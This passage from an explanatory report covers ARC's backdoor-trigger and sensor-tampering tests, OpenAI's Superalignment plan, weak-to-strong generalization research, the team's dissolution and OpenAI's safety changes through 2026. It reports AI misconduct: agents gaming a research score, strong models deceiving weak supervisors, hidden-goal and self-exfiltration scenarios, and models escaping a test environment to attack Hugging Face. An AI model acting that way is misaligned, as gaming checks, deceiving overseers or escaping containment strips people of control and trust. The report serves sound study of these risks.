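Trained networks would be a much better test. Matolcsi said that he would be extremely impressed if one method explained several small networks trained on different tasks, and that this would give him hope for more realistic cases. Winer wrote that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

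ARC would then have to show that its explanations can do what MAD was meant to do. It described suitable tests in 2022. In one, the defender commits to a method, an attacker then trains a network to misbehave on a secret trigger, and the defender has to recognise the trigger when it arrives. Another test uses a small grid world with a diamond on a pressure plate, two cameras, a robot and a robber. A program would have to distinguish cases where the diamond stayed in place from cases where someone pushed objects of the right colour and weight in front of the sensors. Ordinary training could probably solve the grid world, so a high score would prove little unless the program achieved it by comparing reasons, and nobody can yet describe how a program would do that.

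Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks it very likely that good explanations of networks exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is practical. Because ARC's approach is now specific, he thinks there is a significant chance that, if it fails, ARC will know within six to twelve months.

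## What was OpenAI's Superalignment team set up to do, and what did it find?

The Superalignment team lasted less than a year and never built the automated alignment researcher that OpenAI set it up to build. Its best-known result is that a strong model usually outperforms the weaker model that supervises it but falls well short of its own full ability, especially on the task closest to real alignment work. Researchers have since closed most of that gap on small models, but when Anthropic tried one of the new methods on a commercial model, it made no measurable difference.

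### The plan

The OpenAI announcement of July 2023 divided the work on the automated researcher into three parts:

1. Train the system on work that people can't easily judge. The team would use scalable oversight, in which AI helps people evaluate AI. It would also study how a model trained on tasks people can judge behaves on tasks they can't.
2. Check the trained system by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the network.
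3. Test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and finding out whether the checks catch them.

OpenAI would count the problem as solved only if it could also convince other machine learning and safety researchers that it was.

In an interview with Filan (2023), *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike compared the third part of the plan to hiring someone to test a building's security. The team might give a model a harmless secret goal, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase, and see whether it could hide the goal from the checks. He didn't want to train a model to copy itself off the company's computers, in case it succeeded.

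Leike wanted to know by mid-2025 which techniques would make the automated researcher trustworthy, so that most of the remaining work would be engineering. He wanted the researcher mostly finished by mid-2026, leaving a year to use it on aligning superintelligence. The schedule depended on other people building a capable enough model. His team had tried GPT-4 on alignment research and found it "just not smart enough".

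The team had about 20 people and expected to have perhaps 30 by the end of 2023. Leike doubted it would ever exceed a hundred, because AI was supposed to provide the growth in research output. If AI systems did 99% of the tasks, the same people could produce about a hundred times as much research. He summed up the strategy as turning computing power into alignment, which made OpenAI's pledge of computing power so important.

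### Can anyone trust the automated researcher?

Filan raised the most common objection. A system that does original alignment research has to be clever, creative, able to plan, and an expert on how AI systems go wrong, and that combination sounds dangerous in itself. If the team could already make such a system safe, it's hard to see what problems would be left for the system to solve.

Leike thought the danger depended on which skills arrive first, and that people could measure this by testing how well a model lies, or how well it could steal a copy of itself, and comparing the results with how much it helps with research. He also thought the system wouldn't need long-term goals. It could do small tasks, such as reading a paper and suggesting the next experiment, and people could combine the results. Filan replied that choosing the next experiment requires the big picture. Leike answered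 that people could describe the big picture in their instructions and judge each suggestion straight away, without training the system on outcomes that take years to arrive.

He said the remaining problem would be aligning a superintelligence. It would be far more general than an automated researcher, and people would need much more confidence in it. The first automated researcher would start by working out how to align a slightly better version of itself, which would then align the next.

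All of this depends on people being able to recognise good alignment research. Leike argued that evaluating research is easier than doing it, and that AI critics could make evaluation easier still, since a person can confirm a bug much faster than find one. Filan worried that the critics might learn to write criticism that merely sounds right. Leike called this a valid concern and described a way to measure it from a 2022 OpenAI paper. Researchers plant a subtle flaw in a good answer, then train one copy of the model to tell the flawed answer from the original and ask another to write a critique. If the first copy detects many flaws that the second doesn't mention, the model's critiques are leaving out problems it can detect.

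This is a good test for flaws that somebody can plant, but it's less helpful when a whole line of research rests on a mistake nobody has noticed. MIRI's researchers took about three years to lose hope in their programme, and Redwood's team took months to see how far its filter had fallen short. Even if research is easier to evaluate than to do, evaluating it may still be very hard.

### Small supervisors and large students

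The team couldn't experiment on superhuman models, because there weren't any. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, therefore used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system. The experiment worked like this:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task. This was the supervisor.
2. The supervisor labelled new examples, with some mistakes, and they trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
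3. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct answers. Its score was the ceiling.

A student model that learned to match its supervisor's labels perfectly would also copy the supervisor's mistakes. The team hoped the student would do better than its supervisor, because a large model has already learned a great deal from pretraining, the general training on huge amounts of text that comes first. The supervisor doesn't have to teach it the task, only show it which of its abilities to use.

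Burns and his colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the student gets 80%, and the same large model trained on correct answers gets 90%. The student has recovered 20 points of a 30-point gap, so its PGR is two thirds. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as the model trained on correct answers. When the gap is small, a small improvement can give a high PGR. If the supervisor scored 88% and the model trained on correct answers scored 90%, a student at 89% would have a PGR of 0.5.

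The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. The team tested them on 22 text classification datasets on subjects such as ethics and common sense, on chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best move, and on predicting which of several ChatGPT answers people would prefer. Developers use such predictions to train chatbots, so the last task is the closest of the three to real alignment work.

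| Task | Gap recovered with weak labels alone | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Text classification | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | A confidence term, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the two models were closer in size | Going through models of intermediate size |
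| Predicting preferences | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the conversations without the preference labels, which added roughly 10–20 points |

The student models outperformed their weaker supervisors on almost every task, which was not guaranteed in advance. But the results were worst on reward modelling, the task most relevant to alignment. Burns and colleagues concluded that current methods of training on human feedback will probably work poorly on superhuman models without improvement.

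The chess result is a small test of Leike's idea of using one generation of AI to help align the next. With weak labels alone, the share recovered fell as the student grew. The team then added two intermediate models between the small supervisor and the final student, with each model supervising the next larger one. This worked clearly better than one big step. But it helped only a little on text classification in early experiments, and it didn't help at all on preferences.

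### The confidence term

Ordinary training penalises the student whenever it disagrees with the supervisor's label. The team added a second term that rewards the student for being confident in its own prediction, even when the label contradicts it. If a student is 90% sure that a statement is true and the supervisor has labelled it false, ordinary training pushes the student towards "false", while the extra term pushes it back towards "true". The term helped when the student was much more capable than its supervisor, because the student's confident judgements were then usually better than the supervisor's. When the two were similar in ability, the term did little or made things slightly worse.

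The term seems to work by stopping the student from learning its supervisor's mistakes. Without it, a student much larger than its supervisor often improved and then got worse within its first pass through the training examples. On the text tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have recovered about 15 more points of the gap, but this isn't possible in practice because finding that moment requires the correct answers.

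Surprisingly, training on bad labels also seemed to make the large model's own knowledge of the task easier to extract. The team trained simple classifiers to read the correct answer from the large model's internal state. Such a classifier was right 72% of the time before the large model trained on those labels and 78% afterwards. A model trained fully on correct answers reached 82%.

### How the experiment differs from the real problem

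Burns and colleagues stressed two differences. The first is that their student models weren't good at imitating their supervisors. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, although training rewarded copying. A future model trained on a huge amount of human writing may predict human mistakes very well. It could then give the answer a person would give, which is the failure ARC called the human simulator.

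The team tested an extreme case by adding the supervisor's answer to every question, which made copying trivial. The average gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%, and with the confidence term from around 80% to 4.6%. Random mistakes did little damage, because the student couldn't predict them and learned the underlying pattern. So the method depends heavily on what kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. People supervising a superhuman system would make systematic mistakes, such as approving work that looks good, and a capable student could learn these.

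The second difference is that the students had probably seen people do similar tasks during pretraining. GPT-4 may have read thousands of science questions with correct answers, and so needed only a hint to bring out the skill. Pretraining data would contain no such examples of a superhuman ability. As a partial check, the team used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise models that had learned from images without any labels. The students still recovered about half the gap. This is encouraging, but people recognise objects easily, so the test did not involve a superhuman ability.

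The paper also lists assumptions behind the larger plan, which it does not present as safe by default. One is that a model that has only been pretrained has no long-term goals, and so no reason to deceive anyone. Another is that the first useful automated researcher will be only moderately superhuman, perhaps with a ten-thousandfold gap in computing power between supervisor and student. A third is that there will be enough time to use it before anything much more powerful arrives.

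The assumption about goals matters a lot. The students in these experiments had no goals to hide, but a student that did could deliberately agree with its supervisor's mistakes. The confidence term wouldn't help, since it rewards whatever answers the student chooses to give.

### Later tests

Many researchers have since worked on the problem, partly because anyone can study it with small public models. Much of their work supports the 2023 explanation of when the method succeeds. In experiments for *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a strong network trained on only 75 of the supervisor's labels memorised them and did no better than the supervisor. With 2,000 labels, it outperformed the supervisor. With 20,000, it outperformed the supervisor early in training but got worse when trained too long, much as OpenAI's students had.

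Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that, in a simplified setting, the student can surpass its supervisor if pretraining has given it a good enough starting point. The student's performance then rises and levels off at a point determined by the supervisor's systematic errors. This suggests that more labels from the same supervisor won't solve the problem.

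*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic theoretical conclusion. If the pretrained model and the supervisor are both biased, briefly training the model on the supervisor's labels doesn't generally lead to the right answer, however much data there is. The paper includes a procedure with better guarantees, but it is impractical. These results are about simple mathematical models, so they identify a risk more than they predict what GPT-4's successors will do.

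Several groups have tried to make the student more selective. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the strong model first judges whether it needs the supervisor's label for a question, which beat the competing methods in the paper's tests. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) introduced a way to identify reliable supervisors when the new examples differ from the ones they trained on. *Trust Functions* (2026) aims to learn which labels to trust, because students trained on weak labels still lag behind models trained on correct answers.

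Letting the student overrule its supervisor can work well as long as the student is honest. The researchers behind the selective method acknowledged that others had found strong models deceiving weak ones, and that their own filter might not withstand this. According to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025), a misaligned supervisor can also pass its misalignment on to the student, but its researchers had no suitable data to test how easily this happens.

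### Automated researchers in 2026

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used nine AI agents, all copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to work on the team's problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The agents' task was to raise the performance gap recovered. Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had worked on the 2023 paper, were co-authors.

Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and reached a PGR of 0.23 at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They did much better when each started from a different vague suggestion, because otherwise they soon converged on the same few ideas.

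The figure of 0.97 is probably too high, because the agents could submit as many times as they liked and see the score each time, which in effect let them tune their methods to the test. They also tried to game the scoring, and the researchers disqualified the attempts they detected. The results on new tasks are more informative. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths problems and 0.47 on coding problems, where it did about twice as well as the human-tuned methods. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on maths and made the student worse on coding.

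Those experiments used public models with about half a billion and four billion parameters. The researchers also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's own training systems. It improved the score by half a point, which could easily be chance. They suspected their test setup was too simple, but also warned that agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they are given.

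Anthropic had chosen a problem with a single score that a computer can calculate, and it pointed out that most alignment problems are much less tidy. It hoped that a good general solution to this problem would help with the others, because people could then train AI systems to judge research that has no score.

In a follow-up, Anthropic asked Claude to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception and flattery. Depending on the behaviour, Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect benchmark score. The best methods also worked on benchmarks that Claude hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours Claude, which could make more than 150 attempts, whereas the researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise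 their ideas after seeing the results.

In the experiment most like Leike's plan, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, worked on aligning a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is good evidence that AI can speed up a well-defined part of alignment work. But the benchmarks measure failures that people already know how to recognise, whereas the automated researcher planned in 2023 was supposed to help with problems that nobody yet knows how to measure. Anthropic also didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

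### Grants and other papers

OpenAI launched a $10 million grants programme on 14 December 2023 in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individuals, and a one-year fellowship worth $150,000 to graduate students, half of it for living costs. Applicants didn't need any experience in alignment. The programme covered weak-to-strong generalization, scalable oversight, interpretability and other subjects such as honesty and resistance to attack. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the team, gave the deadline as 18 February in a post also titled *Superalignment Fast Grants* (For Our Posterity, 2023).

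The team also built on work its members had done before July 2023. In one project, GPT-4 wrote an explanation of what each neuron in GPT-2 responds to. Leike told Filan that the explanations generally weren't very good, partly because most neurons don't do anything a person would recognise. He valued the project because a computer could both write and score the explanations, so researchers could apply the method to a whole network.

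Former members' work continued to appear in the summer of 2024, after OpenAI had closed the team. In June, OpenAI described a method that broke GPT-4's internal activity into 16 million patterns, many of which people could interpret, and a model that found more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did. A paper in July described training a strong model to write solutions to school maths problems that a weaker model could check. The training also made the solutions easier for people to check.

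## Why did OpenAI dissolve the Superalignment team, and what became of its work?

OpenAI closed the Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. Leike blamed the company's priorities and a shortage of computing power. OpenAI didn't claim that the team's ideas had failed. Other researchers have since taken its main idea, using AI systems to do alignment research, further than the team did, but nobody has shown that it works for the problem the team was set up to solve, aligning AI systems much smarter than humans.

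### From the board crisis to the closure

In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. More than 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter calling for Altman's return, according to The Obsolete Newsletter. Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman returned in less than a week, and Sutskever left the board.

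The crisis was mostly about trust in Altman, and only indirectly about the team's research. Former OpenAI leaders described it in May 2026, when they testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer at the time, complained that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite. Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the board acted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

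But the team lost Sutskever, its most powerful supporter, in the crisis. Kahn's unnamed sources said that he never returned to work and had no role in directing the team after November, although some news reports said he led it remotely. They also said that nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments about computing power. Leike was left to run the team, and its budget depended on Sam Altman, the chief executive Sutskever had helped to fire.

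In April 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, quit because he had lost trust in its leaders. In mid-May Sutskever announced that he was leaving too, and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI.

Leike was much less polite. On Friday 17 May he published a series of posts, reported that day in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. He said safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and his team was finding it harder and harder to do its research. OpenAI's exit terms made public criticism risky at the time, so he probably felt strongly about it. Also on 17 May, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team.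 The company told the roughly 25 remaining members that it would move them to other jobs.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and replied that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They wanted rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop" between testing and development. Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would put more effort into testing the models it was building and less into theories about future ones.

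That would be a reasonable disagreement about method, but it doesn't describe the team's work very well. The team's best-known paper reported experiments on existing models. The team was distinctive because it used such experiments to ask whether supervision would still work once models became more capable than their supervisors. A company can test each new model thoroughly without answering that question, because it concerns models the company hasn't built yet. It also isn't clear that OpenAI's testing was thorough. Fortune (2024) reported, again from unnamed sources, that staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched that same month.

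### What OpenAI promised

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. It linked this compute to the new team at the start of the announcement, but later dedicated it to "solving the problem" and said it expected many teams to contribute. The 20% could therefore be the team's budget or the total for everyone at OpenAI working on the problem.

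OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, which would be a shrinking share of its total as it bought more chips. Some readers thought it meant a fifth of everything OpenAI would have over the next four years. The pledge sounded large under either reading. Leike posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023), and the South China Morning Post described the pledge as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

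One of Kahn's sources said that even the team didn't know how OpenAI would calculate the amount. It might have been 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for the first three years and most of the commitment in the fourth.

These readings differ greatly. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing a year by July 2023, and its annual total then doubled every year, it would have 1,500 units over four years. The table shows how much of this would go to alignment.

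| Reading of the pledge | Units in the first ten months | Units in four years | Share of OpenAI's four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the July 2023 amount, every year | 17 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the July 2023 amount, every year | 4 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 1% a year for three years, then 17% | 1 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 20% of everything OpenAI goes on to have | 17 | 300 | 20% |

By the time OpenAI closed the team, it was due about twenty times as much computing power on the most generous reading as on the least generous. If Kahn's sources are right that the team never got close to 20% of the July 2023 amount, OpenAI fell short on the first reading and the last. On the third reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing and still been on schedule, because most of the computing power wouldn't be due until the year ending in July 2027.

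Nobody at OpenAI is known to have announced a late schedule for providing the computing power. Such a schedule would have made some sense, since the plan was to build an automated researcher and then run many copies of it, but the team needed computing power sooner to build the researcher.

### The refused requests

Kahn's unnamed sources said the team got its computing power through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. They said researchers who needed more between reviews could ask for "flex" compute, but higher-ups routinely rejected the team's requests. According to the sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati and others took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati replied to Kahn's questions. One source said the shortage had kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas, but Kahn's article doesn't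 describe any of them.

Leike's public posts support the general complaint, but he gave no figure and didn't confirm the story about the refused requests. OpenAI has never published what the team received.

Refusals alone don't show that OpenAI's leaders were hostile to the team, since researchers at an AI company nearly always want more chips than it has. But the fixed share was presumably meant to protect alignment research from competition for chips. If the sources are right, the team had to compete like everyone else, without the one person who was good at getting them.

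### Why nobody can check the pledge

To check the pledge, an outsider would need to know how much computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which OpenAI didn't publish. They would also need a schedule, because otherwise a shortfall in the first year might only be a delay. OpenAI also never defined which work counted. For example, teaching ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests could count as alignment research or as ordinary product development.

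The pledge also had no clear owner with the power to hand over the chips and the duty to explain any shortfall. Sutskever came closest, but he lost his influence in November 2023, and the people who rejected the requests also had other research to support. Each refusal looked like a normal budget decision, so nobody could point to a particular day when OpenAI broke its promise.

OpenAI could have fixed most of this easily by promising the team a minimum number of chip-hours every quarter and naming an executive to report on it. An outside auditor could have confirmed the team's share of OpenAI's computing power without revealing the total to competitors.

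OpenAI made the promise vaguer later in 2024. After Leike's criticism, Altman reaffirmed that the company would devote at least 20% of its computing resources to safety measures, according to The Decoder. This version seems to cover all of OpenAI's computing power, including what it bought after July 2023, but it no longer mentions superintelligence, and "safety measures" could include almost anything that makes a product safer. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. That figure is unrelated to the pledge, but it shows that a company could devote a lot of computing power to safety without doing any research on aligning smarter systems.

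### Did OpenAI withdraw its support?

In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) argued that Sutskever and Leike would have left only if the company had clearly abandoned its commitment to safety. He considered whether the team might have become unnecessary, either because OpenAI had learned to make AI safe or because it no longer expected to build anything dangerous, but found this implausible. He reasoned that Sutskever and Leike could have moved to equally prestigious work on making AI more capable, so they had no need to exaggerate the danger to protect their jobs. And if they believed AI was dangerous, OpenAI was probably the best place to do something about it.

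That is a good argument that the team hadn't become obsolete, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had abandoned safety. Sutskever had tried and failed to remove the chief executive, which would have made his position very difficult even at a company that cared a lot about safety. OpenAI's leaders may also have sincerely preferred testing current models to research on future ones. And Leike could leave OpenAI without giving up on the problem, as he soon continued his research at Anthropic.

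Leike's account, the agreement among Kahn's sources and the decision to break up the team all point to the narrower conclusion that OpenAI withdrew support from this team and its long-term research. It's harder to say how much the board crisis contributed. Most of Kahn's sources thought the shortage got worse afterwards, which could mean that OpenAI's leaders punished Sutskever's team or only that the team had lost its advocate. The source who said the shortage existed from the start thought neither was the original cause.

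### Who took over the work

OpenAI said the team's work would continue as part of its wider research. John Schulman, another cofounder, took charge of alignment research. There is good reason to organise the work this way, because a separate safety team can find a problem and still have trouble persuading the people who train the models to fix it. But a company can easily lose track of a long-term project when it is spread across teams. After May 2024, no team at OpenAI had the job of solving superintelligence alignment by 2027.

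Many of the people who could have continued the work also left. Kokotajlo estimated that only about 16 of the about 30 staff who had worked on AGI safety remained by August (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Schulman had left, and so had Collin Burns, the lead author of the weak-to-strong paper, and his co-authors Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu.

Kokotajlo described it as people "individually giving up". He had become a prominent critic of OpenAI and couldn't know everyone's reasons. The 30 people he referred to also weren't the same group as the 25 on the team in May. But the names are easy to check, and he said some of the remaining staff did similar work on other teams, so he wasn't claiming that the research had ended. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

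### The teams that came after

OpenAI has since broken up several more safety teams. Journalists often list them with Superalignment, which can be misleading because the teams did quite different jobs.

The AGI Readiness team worked on policy, including how prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI split up the team. Its economists moved to the chief economist's group, and Brundage helped transfer some projects to a new team called Mission Alignment. He left on fairly good terms, but said OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had become too much for him. He also said that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would disagree.

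Rosie Campbell, who also worked on safety, left OpenAI at the end of 2024. According to Courthouse News, she testified in Musk's lawsuit that she left after OpenAI had disbanded two of its safety teams. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reported that OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI still had a better approach to safety than Musk's AI company, xAI.

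OpenAI called its Mission Alignment team "a support function" that helped staff and the public understand the company's mission, according to Data Phoenix. Despite its name, the team didn't do technical alignment research. OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 and moved its seven employees to other teams, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported. Its leader, Josh Achiam, became "chief futurist" and had left the company by August. OpenAI described the change as a routine reorganisation, which is plausible for a team of seven. Neither this team nor AGI Readiness was really a successor to Superalignment, so closing them is weak evidence of whether OpenAI supported the research.

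The Preparedness team matters more, because it tests whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI set it up in 2023 under Aleksander Madry, a professor at MIT, and moved him to other work in mid-2024. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team a few weeks earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the claim and added OpenAI's denial. The company said that leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for its earlier report and said the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team.

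This dispute is partly about what "disbanded" means. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risks. The Next Web pointed out that this puts the analysis next to the engineers who can act on it, but also that no single team looks at all the risks together any more.

A month earlier, OpenAI had merged its safety and research organisations under a new vice president, and Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety, had left, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI had chosen much the same arrangement for Superalignment's work two years before.

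### Alignment at OpenAI in late 2026

The problem the team had worked on became much more urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training and tightened its rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the new system. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and regularly has its strongest models try to break out of confinement. Staff must complete a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before outsiders can use it. OpenAI also monitors nearly all internal use and has started writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

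More than three years into a four-year effort to solve alignment, OpenAI said it relies heavily on confinement during this research stage because it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. The safeguards may well be good, but most of them contain and monitor a model whose goals might be wrong, while the Superalignment team wanted to find a way to give it the right goals.

Monitoring may also get harder as models improve. Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, has warned that AI companies may need to slow down as AI does more of the research and monitoring becomes less reliable (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*, 2026). Madry, who had left OpenAI in May, returned in October to work with Pachocki on safety. The same month David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic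 calling the company's culture broken (both in Infobae, *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa*, 2026). In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that it put growth ahead of safety.

In December Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They argued that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if people could no longer understand what it was doing. OpenAI had hoped in 2023 to solve alignment for systems much smarter than people, but its leaders now wanted to limit how much smarter the systems get, at least until safety techniques are more trusted.

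Their proposal has some of the same weaknesses as the compute pledge. They did not settle who would enforce the limits, and they suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's perplexity figures because they come from the company's internal code.

OpenAI has done somewhat better on its promise to let in outside evaluators. In September 2026 Altman pledged to match Anthropic's offer of independent evaluators with the same access as employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would examine its models and safeguards from the inside: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, who follows AI closely, praised the choice in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued that their access fell short of what Altman had promised. Apollo, for example,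 can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

Even so, this pledge is much easier to check than the one about computing power. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. Apollo can say publicly when OpenAI declines to confirm something. It will also test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this, which is close to the third part of the Superalignment plan.

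### What happened to the automated researcher

Leike's group at Anthropic has come closest to continuing the original programme. In Anthropic's 2026 experiments, AI agents improved weak-to-strong training and a weaker model helped to align a stronger one. These experiments are a small working version of Leike's plan, but they cover only failures that people already know how to measure.

OpenAI also pursued automated research for a broader purpose. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct it and set priorities. According to "OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI" (Help Net Security, September 2026), people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours. OpenAI wants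 a full automated researcher by March 2028.

The Superalignment team wanted its automated researcher mostly finished by mid-2026, so OpenAI is slightly behind the old schedule. The bigger difference is that the team wanted the system to work on alignment before anyone built something much more powerful, while OpenAI's automated intern helps with AI research in general, including research that makes models more capable. An automated researcher that speeds up alignment and capabilities research equally doesn't give alignment more of a head start.

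OpenAI also pointed out that as AI takes over more of the work, the tasks it can't do take up more of the researchers' time and slow everything else down. If people must still do a share *s* of the original work, research output can grow by a factor of at most 1/*s*. Leike's hundredfold increase assumed that AI would do 99% of the tasks, which makes *s* 1%. If judging whether the results are right takes 10% of the original effort, the increase is at most tenfold. Judging is probably a larger share of alignment research than of most other AI research, because many important alignment questions have no score that a computer can calculate.

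Leike had hoped that AI would become useful for research before it became dangerous. In the same month that OpenAI announced its intern, it gave its model Astra the highest rating on its scale for cyber capabilities, meaning that with the right tools and access Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step help. So AI became useful for research and dangerous at about the same time, while OpenAI still needed people to direct the research. The plan could still work, but developers have to contain the systems they hope will solve alignment.

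### Did the programme fail, or only its host?

At the trial in 2026, Sutskever said that the Superalignment team had been doing OpenAI's most important long-term work, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. He would be inclined to think well of a team he had led, but later events partly support him. Many researchers took up weak-to-strong generalization, and both companies now treat automated research as a main goal. People with other options probably wouldn't have kept working on the idea if it had been hopeless.

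Still, the survival of the team's work doesn't show that the team would have succeeded with its 20% share of computing power. The team worked for only ten months on a four-year plan, and neither its results nor later ones show that an automated researcher can solve an alignment problem that people don't know how to score. The only confident conclusion is that more computing power would have let the team find out sooner whether its plan worked.

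The loss of OpenAI's support exposed a weakness in the Superalignment team's plan, which depended on a company that also wanted the chips for its products. The team needed the best models and a great many chips, and few employers could provide both. MIRI's mathematicians, by contrast, mostly needed time to think, so they could carry on after their organisation stopped paying them. The Superalignment plan could only work inside a company that kept funding it, and OpenAI's pledge did nothing to ensure that it would.

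## Do other stopped alignment programmes follow the same patterns?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) have each publicly explained why they moved away from a line of safety research. DeepMind's case looks much like Redwood's, because a simple method did better than the sophisticated one the team had hoped to rely on. ARIA dropped part of its programme mainly because it expected AI companies to do the work anyway, which none of the five causes covers. These two cases don't show how often alignment research ends for such reasons, since most research that ends probably does so without a public explanation.

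### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

In April 2024, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, said in its first progress update that its two main goals were to do more basic research on sparse autoencoders and to use them on larger models.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents another model's internal state, a long list of numbers, as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. It learns the dictionary without being given meanings for the entries. Researchers hoped each entry would match a concept a person could name, such as deception, and that the whole dictionary would then show which concepts a model was using.

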